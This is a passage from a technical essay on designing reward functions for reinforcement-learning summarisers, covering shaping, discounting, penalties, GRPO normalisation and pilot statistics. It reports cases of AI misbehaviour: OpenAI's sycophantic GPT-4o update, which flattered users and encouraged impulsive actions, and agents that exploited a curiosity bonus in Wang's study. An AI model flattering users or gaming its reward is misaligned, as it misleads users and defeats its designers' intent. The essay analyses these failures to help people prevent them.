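| Score paid after every action | 0.50 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.50 | 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3.00 |
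| Increase paid after every action | 0.50 + 0.50 + 0 = 1.00 | 5 × 0.15 + 0 = 0.75 |

Giving the full score as the reward at each step counts the first sentence again at every later step, including the finish. This favours summaries with many short sentences and those that put high-scoring sentences first. It also multiplies the position bonus. If the policy inserts an opening sentence first in a three-sentence summary, that sentence's 0.9 bonus is counted four times.

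Rioux and colleagues attribute the drop to their settings, which included a discount factor of 1 and were unsuited to immediate rewards. This explanation fits the arithmetic, because at γ = 1 every repeated bonus counts in full. A lower discount factor would have made the repeated bonuses smaller, and rewarding only increases would have removed them. The researchers did not try rewarding only increases, so we don't know how much of the loss it would have recovered.

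Rewarding each increase in the score doesn't change which summary is best, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. If the original reward is the final score, given only at the finish, and the potential is the score of the partial summary, then each insert earns the increase in the score. At the finish, the policy receives the final score minus an equal potential, which is zero. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, split ROUGE into such increases for each word of a headline, because their method needs a score at every word.

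The equivalence is exact only at γ = 1. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Adaptive Single- and Multi-Document Summarization* (Henß, Mieskes and Gurevych) rewards the increase in ROUGE after each sentence, but with a discount factor of 0.01. The next sentence's gain then counts for a hundredth of its value and the one after that for a ten-thousandth, so the policy in effect picks whichever sentence raises ROUGE most immediately. Suppose sentence A adds 0.20 now and lets the next sentence add only 0.05, while sentence B adds 0.18 and lets the next add 0.15. B leads to the better summary, by 0.33 to 0.25, but the policy takes A because the discounted values are 0.2005 for A and 0.1815 for B.

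Henß and colleagues chose 0.01 by experiment and warn that a higher value can lead to overfitting. Choosing greedily may have lost them little. In *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019) searched news articles for the sentences that would score best against the reference once a second network had rewritten them. Adding the best sentence one at a time reached a ROUGE-1 of 55.27, only slightly below the 55.51 reached by trying all combinations of up to five sentences. Their documents and setup differ from those of Henß and colleagues.

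Bae and colleagues trained their policy on increases in ROUGE-L for the whole summary, and cite the 1999 theorem as showing that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Their discount factor is 0.95, so this is only approximately true. A summary that gains 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 ends at 0.40, but its discounted reward is 0.376. One that gains 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04 ends at 0.39, with a discounted reward of 0.384. The slightly worse summary gets more reward because its gains come earlier. They also add a bonus of 0.08 times the final ROUGE-L when the policy stops. This bonus is harmless in itself because it is proportional to the main reward, and it is too small to change the ranking of these two summaries.

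Their experiments compare this reward with an older one that matches each chosen sentence to a single reference sentence. The newer reward raised ROUGE-1 from 40.82 to 40.85, or from 41.58 to 41.90 with an extra step that reduces repetition. Both versions give a reward at every step, so the experiments compare what the reward measures and do not test whether rewarding increases works better than giving a single reward at the end.

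Discounting also affects the lead bonus. Suppose a designer adds 0.05 per lead sentence and subtracts 0.15 at the end, but leaves γ out of the formula. At a discount factor of 0.95, the attendance list still gets a net bonus of about 0.014. At 0.01 it gets about 0.05, because discounting practically eliminates the final deduction. The full formula avoids this by shrinking the per-sentence bonuses to match the discounted deduction.

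### Penalties that work as rules

A designer who wants to rule something out can set a penalty so large that breaking the rule never raises the total reward. How large it must be depends on the scale of the main reward. Ryang and Abekawa's −1 for an overlong summary is large enough, because an empty summary scores 0 and a single opening sentence usually scores around 1, so any sensible summary within the limit scores higher.

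The same number is much weaker in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They wanted each summary to have a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, so that they could cut the text off neatly there before showing it to labelers. During training, a summary without such a break gets a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. But they had scaled the reward model so that summaries from the starting model average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts −1 only one standard deviation below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of the starting model's summaries score lower than that and would gain from leaving out the line break. The penalty gets stronger as training raises the typical score, so it is weakest at the start, when the policy still has to learn the rule.

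Ding and Soricut's rule concerns stuttering. Their headline writer sometimes produced the same word several times in a row, as in "US R&B singer Marie Marie Marie Marie". They added a penalty of −1 for any word identical to the one before it, and another −1 for ending a headline before it reaches the length of the reference. During training, the method picks each word with a probability proportional to

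exp( log-probability under the policy + W × (increase in ROUGE + penalties) )

where W is 10,000 at some words and 0 at others, at random. When W is 10,000, a repeated word is practically impossible.

The factor of 10,000 multiplies both ROUGE and the penalty, so it makes the whole reward override the policy's own tendencies without changing the balance between the two terms. The penalty outweighs ROUGE because the ROUGE score used here cannot exceed 1 for an entire headline, so one repeated word is very unlikely to add enough to make up for losing 1.

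With the repetition penalty in place, the headline continued "Marie Christina has". Ding and Soricut also apply the penalty when they test the system, which blocks the repeat whatever the policy has learned. The example therefore can't show whether training taught the policy to avoid repeating words. Such a strict rule also blocks legitimate repeats, so the system could never produce the band name Duran Duran.

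A hard rule is safer than a small bonus when a program can check the condition exactly and the designers would accept no exceptions, however good the summary is otherwise. A length limit is a clear example. If staying within the limit adds 0.05 to the reward, a policy that can gain 0.06 on ROUGE by exceeding it will do so. Making violations impossible is even safer. Henß and colleagues let the policy choose only sentences that still fit, so the summary cannot be too long and the reward needs no length term.

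This also avoids a problem that large penalties cause in GRPO. Suppose three summaries in a group have rewards of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, and a fourth breaks a rule and gets −10. The advantages are about 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 and −1.73, so the policy learns to follow the rule but learns almost nothing about which of the other three summaries is best. If all four break the rule and receive the same fixed score, the policy learns nothing from that document. If the starting model usually breaks a rule, it is therefore better to enforce that rule during generation than through the reward.

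Rules of any kind work poorly for lead sentences. Requiring the opening sentence in every summary would suit most news stories, but it would also put the attendance list into every summary of the council's minutes. A preference with that many exceptions has to be weighed against the main reward, either as an ordinary kept bonus or as one that the designers cap or give only under certain conditions.

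## Setting the weight from a small pilot

A bonus that the policy keeps needs a weight, and no theorem determines what it should be. Most designers try a few values in a pilot, a small trial run, and keep the one that looks best. This works when the differences are large. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The best one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Summarisers often differ by far less. Narayan and colleagues' trained system beat its lead baseline by only 0.004 on ROUGE-1, and a small pilot can't measure a difference that small.

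### Where published weights come from

Ryang and Abekawa chose the 0.9 in their score using 30 clusters of news articles from the previous year's competition. They wanted the learner to converge and to come close to the highest score that an exact search could find. That is a sensible test of a learning algorithm, but it doesn't test whether the score rewards good summaries. Their results on the 50 test clusters suggest that the score is a poor guide to quality. The exact search's summaries had the highest possible scores but a ROUGE-1 of 0.347, while the learned policy's summaries only came near those scores and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.390. A cruder search that added one sentence at a time got 0.306, so a weaker search doesn't in itself improve ROUGE-1. The comparison doesn't separate the position term from the rest of the score, but a designer who tunes for the highest total reward could still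 make the summaries worse.

Rioux and colleagues inherited that 0.9, and described the weight on similarity to the query in their other version as "arbitrarily chosen".

A pilot of the bonus itself is harder to find. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, ran one for an assistant that can ask its user questions while it works on code or searches for information. On top of the reward for the task, the assistant gets 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each question that the user thinks about and can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would take the user real work. The pilot compared three settings:

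| Setting | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.39% |
| Penalties only | 0.806 | 0.722 | 89.57% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.72% |

The penalties cut the number of bad questions from 2.26 to 0.08. Adding the bonus left that number at 0.08 and raised the number of good questions from 0.72 to 1.02. These results reasonably support having both terms, but they give little basis for choosing their size, since the comparison doesn't include a bonus of 0.02 or 0.20. The pilot also counted only questions, so it could not have shown whether the assistant asked better questions but solved fewer tasks.

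The 0.05 bonus may also have less effect than it appears to. Sun and colleagues' formula for the advantage caps each attempt's reward at 1. An assistant that solves the task completely already has a reward of 1, so asking good questions adds nothing.

### What trial and error produces

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To study the consequences, the researchers simulated a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

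Researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents kept themselves fed. Then they changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. The rankings were barely correlated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. With one reward, agents were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. The weight that performs best in a pilot may therefore be a poor choice for a full run with other settings.

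Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. Participants tried about four rewards on average. Of the rewards they submitted, 83% led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% still did when food and water were in opposite corners. The rest failed to describe the task properly. The newspaper's bonus has the same fault, because it works on the archive but fails on the council minutes.

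Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Most of the mistakes came from how people thought about rewards. Of the participants, 83% rated how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as partial progress, and the best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer who gives 0.05 per lead sentence because lead sentences are "fairly good" can make the same mistake, since the policy can collect the 0.05 three times.

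This is one toy world, and it may exaggerate how sensitive rewards are to the settings. But the participants knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve, while the designers of a summariser have no exact definition of a good summary.

### What twenty documents can show

Suppose the newspaper trains one summariser with a lead bonus and one without. Both summarise the same 20 articles, and for each article the editors subtract the ROUGE score without the bonus from the score with it. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, their average has a standard error of 0.08 ÷ √20, or about 0.018. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about ±0.035. If the editors see an average gain of 0.02, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.055.

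The number of documents needed to detect a true gain with 80% probability is roughly

documents = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ gain )²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 corresponds to the 80%. Twenty documents are enough for a gain of 0.05. A gain of 0.02 takes about 125, a gain of 0.01 takes about 500, and the 0.004 between Narayan and colleagues' system and the lead baseline would take more than 3,000. If the true gain is 0.01 and the newspaper tests on 20 articles, it has about a 9% chance of a statistically significant result. The better summariser will come out behind about 29% of the time.

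Trying more weights also inflates the winner's apparent gain. Suppose eight weights are all exactly as good as no bonus, and their errors are independent. The best of eight random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the winning weight shows a false gain of about 0.025. If the newspaper compares all eight with the same no-bonus run, their errors are partly shared and the false gain falls to roughly 0.018, which is still nearly twice the real gain of 0.01 it was hoping to find.

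Training also involves luck. Ryang and Abekawa ran the same system ten times, and its ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.385 to 0.393. Ten runs by Rioux and colleagues spanned 0.010, so two runs with the same weight can differ by as much as the gain in this example. Both systems train anew for each cluster, so some of the luck averages out over 50 clusters. When a designer trains a single network for all documents, a lucky run can score higher on all of them, so averaging out the luck takes more training runs rather than more test documents.

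An average can also miss the documents that matter most. If 5% of the newspaper's documents resembled council minutes, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing none of them.

### A weight means little without the KL penalty

Even a perfect measurement of a weight's effect would hold only for the rest of the training setup, and the KL penalty is the easiest part to calculate. Let r(y) be the main reward plus the weighted bonus for a summary y. Training maximises the average of r(y) minus the KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues use, with strength β. As long as this quantity is higher for some summaries than for others, the policy can gain by shifting probability towards them. At the optimum it is the same for every summary, and solving for π(y) gives

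π(y) = π₀(y) × e^( r(y)/β ) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus multiplies each summary's starting probability by e to the power of its reward divided by β.

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's summaries are lead-style, meaning that they mostly repeat the opening, and that all summaries have the same main reward. The odds of a lead-style summary start at 1 to 9. A total bonus of 0.2 at β = 0.1 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of lead-style summaries to about 45%. At β = 0.03 the multiplier is about 786 and the share is about 99%. The same calculation gives the other shares in this table:

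| Total bonus | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 45% | 76% |
| 0.20 | 45% | 86% | 99% |

If a newspaper ran its pilot at β = 0.1 and then lowered β to let the final system improve further, the same bonus would produce a very different summariser.

The same exponential applies to differences in the main reward. If lead-style summaries have a main reward 0.1 lower than the others, a bonus of 0.2 puts them 0.1 ahead, and their share is the one in the middle row. If their main reward is 0.2 lower, the bonus cancels the difference and their share stays at 10% for any β. The bonus therefore has the most influence where the main reward differs little between summaries, and those are the cases where measuring ROUGE in a pilot will reveal the least.

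### When the weight cancels out

In GRPO, a tenfold change in the weight can make no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier group of four summaries, each has a main reward of 0.40 and two get a bonus. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.5 raises the standard deviation from 0.005 to 0.25, but the advantages stay at −1, −1, +1 and +1.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this effect for their own training method. They train a small language model on maths problems without an answer key. The model writes eight solutions, and the most common answer counts as correct. Solutions that agree with it get a reward of 1 and the others get −1. A bonus then raises or lowers each agreeing solution's reward by at most 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty varied while it wrote. An agreeing solution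 therefore always gets at least 0.95, so the bonus can never push it below a disagreeing one.

That looks safe, but when all eight solutions agree, the bonus is the only thing that distinguishes them. Gwak and Ritter show that the advantage is then

advantage = w × (b − mean of b) ÷ (w × s + ε) = (b − mean of b) ÷ (s + ε/w)

Here b is a solution's bonus before weighting, s is the standard deviation of b within the group, and ε is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. The weight w appears only in ε/w. For the four summaries above, s is 0.5, so the weight would have to fall to about 0.000002 before the advantages halved. Gwak and Ritter's program calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the size of the group, which would give advantages of ±0.87 instead of ±1, again for practically any weight.

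They also trained a model with random numbers in place of the designed bonus. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% with no bonus, 26.0% with the random one and 27.6% with the designed one. The 95% interval for the difference between the designed and random bonuses just includes zero, so the content of the bonus probably helped, but this isn't certain.

In a mixed group, where the main rewards differ, the weight matters again. Here two of four summaries get a bonus, including the one with the lowest main reward:

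| Main reward | Bonus? | Advantage, no bonus | Advantage, weight 0.01 | Advantage, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | yes | −1.34 | −1.32 | +0.45 |
| 0.30 | no | −0.45 | −0.50 | −1.34 |
| 0.40 | yes | +0.45 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| 0.50 | no | +1.34 | +1.32 | −0.45 |

At 0.01 the bonus hardly changes anything. At 0.5 it makes the worst summary more likely and the best one less likely.

ROUGE rarely gives two different summaries exactly the same score, but a near-tie is enough. If the main rewards are 0.400, 0.401, 0.402 and 0.403, and the two lowest get a bonus of 0.01, their advantages are about +0.9 and +1.1, while the other two get −1.1 and −0.9. The spread of the total depends on both terms and on how they move together:

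variance of total = variance of M + w² × variance of B + 2w × covariance of M and B

*CorrGRPO* (2026) analyses GRPO with several rewards in this way and finds that rewards with a large scale can dominate the adjustment. For a lead bonus, the covariance is probably positive on news and negative on council minutes, so a single weight has a different effect on each kind of document.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what this does over a whole training run. Language-model agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. A bonus rewarded them for getting better at predicting what they would see next, at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Often every attempt in a group failed, and then even a tiny bonus could determine which attempts training reinforced. All three runs ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%, because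 the agents had learned to stay where nothing unpredictable happens. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the bonus.

Removing the division makes the advantages in the first example ±0.005 at a weight of 0.01 and ±0.25 at 0.5, so the weight works as designers expect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) leaves the division out of all its methods, and points out that in groups of two the division preserves only which reward is higher. But removing it isn't always enough. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used one reward for correctness and one for format to train models to call software tools. Without the division, the models never properly learned the format.

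Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group, apply the weights, and then add the results. In a group with equal main rewards, the main reward contributes 0 and the bonus contributes ±1 times its weight, so a weight of 0.01 makes the bonus's contribution small again. They still warn that if one reward is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever its weight. This bonus is very easy to earn, because the model only has to copy the first three sentences.

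### What a short run misses

Training moves a policy away from the starting model gradually, so a short pilot mostly measures the starting model. In another invented example, 10% of the newspaper's summaries are lead-style at first, and every 100 training steps multiply the odds of a lead-style summary by 1.5. After 100 steps the share is 14%, which on 20 documents is about three lead-style summaries instead of two, a difference nobody would notice. After 1,000 steps the share is 87%.

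Behaviour can also reverse during training. Sun and colleagues trained a version of their assistant without the reward for following the user's preferences and tested it on preferences not seen in training. It improved for about 100 steps and then got worse. Its score on one preference, for questions in the JSON data format, fell from about 1.00 to about 0.30. A pilot that ended at step 100 would have suggested that the assistant didn't need the reward.

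In Wang's larger models, success rose at first and then collapsed, never exceeding the level reached by training without the bonus. A designer who saw only the early rise would have thought the bonus was working, but a comparison with a full run at weight zero would have given less reason to think so.

A weak optimiser can hide a problem with the reward, just as a short run can. Ryang and Abekawa's exact search produced summaries with higher rewards but lower ROUGE than those from their learned policy. If a designer tests a reward on a small model and then uses it to train a much more capable one, the second model may find high-scoring summaries that the first never produced.

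### An added signal that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike a hand-written bonus, this signal gets its scores from users, but it enters the total reward in the same way. OpenAI explains that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its earlier statement,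 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the answers.

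OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no weights, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But each change had looked beneficial by itself, which illustrates the risk of testing changes separately. The same problem can arise in a summariser. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and bonuses for lead sentences, length and keywords each have a weight of 0.2, the main reward has 83% of the total weight in each separate pilot and 63% in the final system.

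### A pilot protocol

The following steps would have caught many of these problems, at the price of a much larger pilot.

1. **Fix the criterion before the first run.** It should measure the intended objective and leave the bonus out. For the newspaper, it could be the share of questions that readers can answer from the summary, with separate results for news and minutes. The designers should also write down how large a gain would justify the bonus. A high score on a benchmark isn't enough: in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies for simulated robots got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and two human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.

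2. **Include weight zero.** Without it, the pilot can only say which bonus is best, and the answer may be none. The other weights should be far apart, for example 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. With GRPO, it also helps to record how often the bonus varies more within a group than the main reward does. Designers can estimate this from the starting model's summaries before any training.

3. **Train several times at each weight, with different random seeds.** Three runs per weight are a bare minimum. If the runs at one weight differ from each other as much as they differ from the runs at weight zero, the pilot has not found an effect.

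4. **Use fresh documents to measure the gain.** The designers pick the weight on one set of documents and then compare it with weight zero on another. The winner's false gain of 0.025 came from picking the luckiest of eight results, and the luck of the first set of documents doesn't carry over to the second. New training runs for the chosen weight remove the luck of the first runs as well. For a gain of 0.01, the second set needs about 500 documents, and it should include every kind of document that the summariser will meet in use.

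5. **Train as hard as in the real run.** That means the same model, β, learning rate, group size and number of steps, along with any other bonuses that the final system will have. Four weights with three seeds each then take twelve full training runs. If that costs too much, it is better to compare weight zero with a single other weight than to shorten all twelve.

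## Checking the reward before training

Five checks can find some faults in the reward before any training, so it doesn't take twelve full training runs to discover them. The easiest check takes an afternoon and a spreadsheet, while the most laborious needs people to read summaries and answer questions about them.

### Pairs with an obvious order

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks for rewards. One compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine published driving rewards that the researchers could test this way gave the crash a higher total. The other two failed a stricter test, which measures how rarely a car must crash before the reward favours driving over staying parked. Even the strictest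 of the nine would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do.

Designers of a summariser can do the same with pairs of summaries. For each document, they write two summaries, one of which any editor would prefer, and calculate the total reward of both. They should include some documents where the bonus is likely to go wrong. For a lead bonus, this could be a feature article that opens with an anecdote about a patient and gets to its findings on waiting times ten sentences later. Here are four invented pairs for the newspaper, with a bonus of 0.05 per lead sentence. The main reward comes before each arrow and the total after it.

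| Document | Better summary | Worse summary |
|---|---|---|
| News story | First three sentences: 0.40 → 0.55 | Background: 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Match report | Two lead sentences and the final score: 0.45 → 0.55 | First three sentences: 0.36 → 0.51 |
| Feature on hospital waits | Findings: 0.33 → 0.33 | Anecdote: 0.25 → 0.40 |
| Council minutes | Vote: 0.30 → 0.30 | Attendance list: 0.20 → 0.35 |

The main reward ranks all four pairs correctly, but the total ranks the feature and the minutes wrongly. All four pairs stay in the right order if the bonus weight is below 0.08 ÷ 3, or about 0.027, which is where the feature flips. The minutes flip at 0.033 and the match report at 0.09. But these pairs give no reason to have a bonus, since the main reward already ranks them correctly without one. Designers who think the bonus helps should be able to add a pair that the main reward ranks wrongly and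 the bonus corrects.

Knox and colleagues suggest a more precise comparison for checking a specific unwanted behaviour. The designer takes an output that shows the behaviour, makes the smallest change that removes it, and compares the two total rewards. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. With the lead bonus, replacing a later sentence with an opening one adds 0.05, so the total rises if the main reward falls by less than that. If the main reward is ROUGE-1 and the reference has 60 words, 0.05 equals three matched words, so the policy gains by replacing a useful sentence with an opening one whenever the swap loses fewer than three.

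With dozens of pairs, it helps to have a single number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient:

coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √( (P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that people and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in people's judgement. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. For the four pairs above, it is 1 for the main reward and (2 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0 for the total. A potential-based bonus leaves the coefficient unchanged if both summaries in each pair come from the same document.

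A reward with a fairly high coefficient can still have a serious fault. In one of the paper's examples, a driving reward ranks five out of six pairs correctly, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. In the remaining pair, it ranks a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked. Designers should therefore look at the pairs that failed as well as the coefficient.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with reinforcement-learning experience, using the food-and-water grid world from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants compared two rewards at a time and picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's exact performance measure. Summaries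 have no such measure and editors disagree, so the benefit for a summariser is probably smaller.

A follow-up used a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of landings by eye. Landers trained on rewards from the six participants who saw the coefficient reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The standard error of that 20% is also 20 points, as it would be if one participant's lander always reached the pad and the other four never did, so the true size of the gap is very uncertain. Both groups still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

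A list of pairs covers only the failures somebody thought of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes verifying by hand that a driving reward never encourages undesired behaviour as impractical, and the same is surely true of text. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues collected more varied behaviour from agents they had partly trained on different rewards. A summariser's designers can easily get some variety from lead-3 (the first three sentences of the source), the last three sentences, random sentences and samples from the starting model.

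### The highest-scoring summary

Searching for the summary with the highest total reward can find bad summaries that nobody thought of. An article of 40 sentences has 9,880 possible three-sentence summaries, and a program can score them all. A cluster of ten articles with 400 sentences in total has about a billion possible four-sentence summaries, so designers need a method such as integer linear programming, which can find the highest-scoring combination without trying each one. An abstractive summariser has too many possible outputs for either approach. The nearest substitute is to draw many summaries from the starting model and take the one with the highest total reward.

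Someone then reads the highest-scoring summary. If it is the attendance list, the reward has failed. Repeating the search with the bonus weight set to zero shows whether the bonus caused the failure.

Ryang and Abekawa's exact search optimised the same score better than their learner did, but produced worse summaries as measured by ROUGE. It scored 0.347 against the learner's 0.390 on ROUGE-1, 0.075 against 0.095 on ROUGE-2, and 0.312 against 0.338 on ROUGE-L. The differences were statistically significant.

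Rioux and colleagues concluded that the reward had clear room for improvement, which was one of their reasons for writing a new one. Ryang and Abekawa had offered a different explanation. Their learner describes each summary by 104 numbers and estimates the average score of all the summaries that share those numbers, so it can settle on a good summary that has a low score. Most of the numbers record which prominent words the summary covers, and ROUGE rewards something similar. A comparison in the same paper fits this explanation. A method without reinforcement learning, which covers as much important content as possible within the length limit, had a ROUGE-1 of 0.39033, close to the learner's 0.39013. The learner's good results may have come more from the numbers it used to describe summaries than from the score it was maximising.

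That would explain why the learner did well, but the reward still gave its highest scores to summaries that were worse than others available. The remaining defence of the reward is that ROUGE is a rough measure and may have undervalued the summaries found by exact search. Ryang and Abekawa did not report a human evaluation that could settle this.

The result also doesn't show whether the position term, the weak redundancy penalty or the similarity measure was at fault. Rioux and colleagues raised ROUGE-1 while keeping the position term, using a new similarity measure that also strengthened the redundancy penalty. So the other parts probably caused some of the problem, but the position term may have contributed too. An exact search on the original score without the position term would separate its effect from theirs, and it needs no training.

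This check has two weaknesses. A trained policy may never reach the maximum reward, especially with a strong KL penalty, so a terrible top-scoring summary does not prove that training will go wrong. And a good top-scoring summary does not show that the reward ranks the other summaries correctly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A as the user wants, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C instead of B. For a summariser, a tighter length limit could rule out the best summary in the same way.

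### How far the bonus moves the reward

A comparison of two whole rewards has to ignore differences that don't matter. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy the same, and so does a potential-based bonus. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) ignores both. It first adjusts the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

adjusted R = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

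The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1, including R(s, a, s′). The average of R(s, A, S′) also falls by 1, but the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 adds γ to the first term and subtracts γ from the second. The last term removes any constant the designer added to every reward.

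The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) ÷ 2 )

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Calculating EPIC exactly requires the reward for every possible step, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as feasible only in small environments. The formula also pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for jumps that no summariser makes, such as from an empty summary to a finished one about something else. Gleave and colleagues estimated the distance from samples and also tested a simpler version, which correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. That version ignores potential-based shaping only if all episodes share the same start state and the same end state. Summaries of a single document all start from the same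 empty summary, and giving every finished summary a potential of zero has the same effect as a shared end state. The simpler version therefore suits a summariser if designers apply it to one document at a time.

Here it is for four summaries each of a news story and the council minutes:

| Lead sentences | News, main | News, total | Minutes, main | Minutes, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
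| 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For the news story, the correlation is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. For the minutes, the correlation is −0.98 and the distance is 0.996, so the bonus has almost completely reversed the main reward.

In GRPO, the correlation between the main reward and the total reward equals the average product of their advantages, so a negative value means that training on that document works against the main reward. If all the main rewards in a group are equal, the correlation is undefined and the bonus alone determines the advantages. Designers should count those groups separately.

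The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the data used to measure it. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward called Mirage. In a maze, it matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. On the steps of a randomly moving agent, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than a learned reward's 0.036. On an expert's steps, Mirage's distance was 0.00005. Only a mixture of the two included the remote spot often enough to reveal the difference, and on that mixture the distance was 0.397. But agents trained on the learned reward had an average return of −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage had −30.4. Like the random and expert data, the newspaper's archive has a gap, because it contains no minutes.

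Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage. The return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

K is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample, as they do with Mirage. The limit also grows without bound as γ approaches 1, the value that Ryang and Abekawa used. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, including Gleave, criticise the guarantee for covering only optimal policies. They propose distances that also account for how actions change the state, and prove upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss. How actions change the state is easy to specify for an extractive summariser, because inserting a sentence always has the same result.

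These distances do not show whether the bonus is an improvement, because a bonus that corrects a fault in ROUGE moves the total reward away from the main reward, just as a harmful one does.

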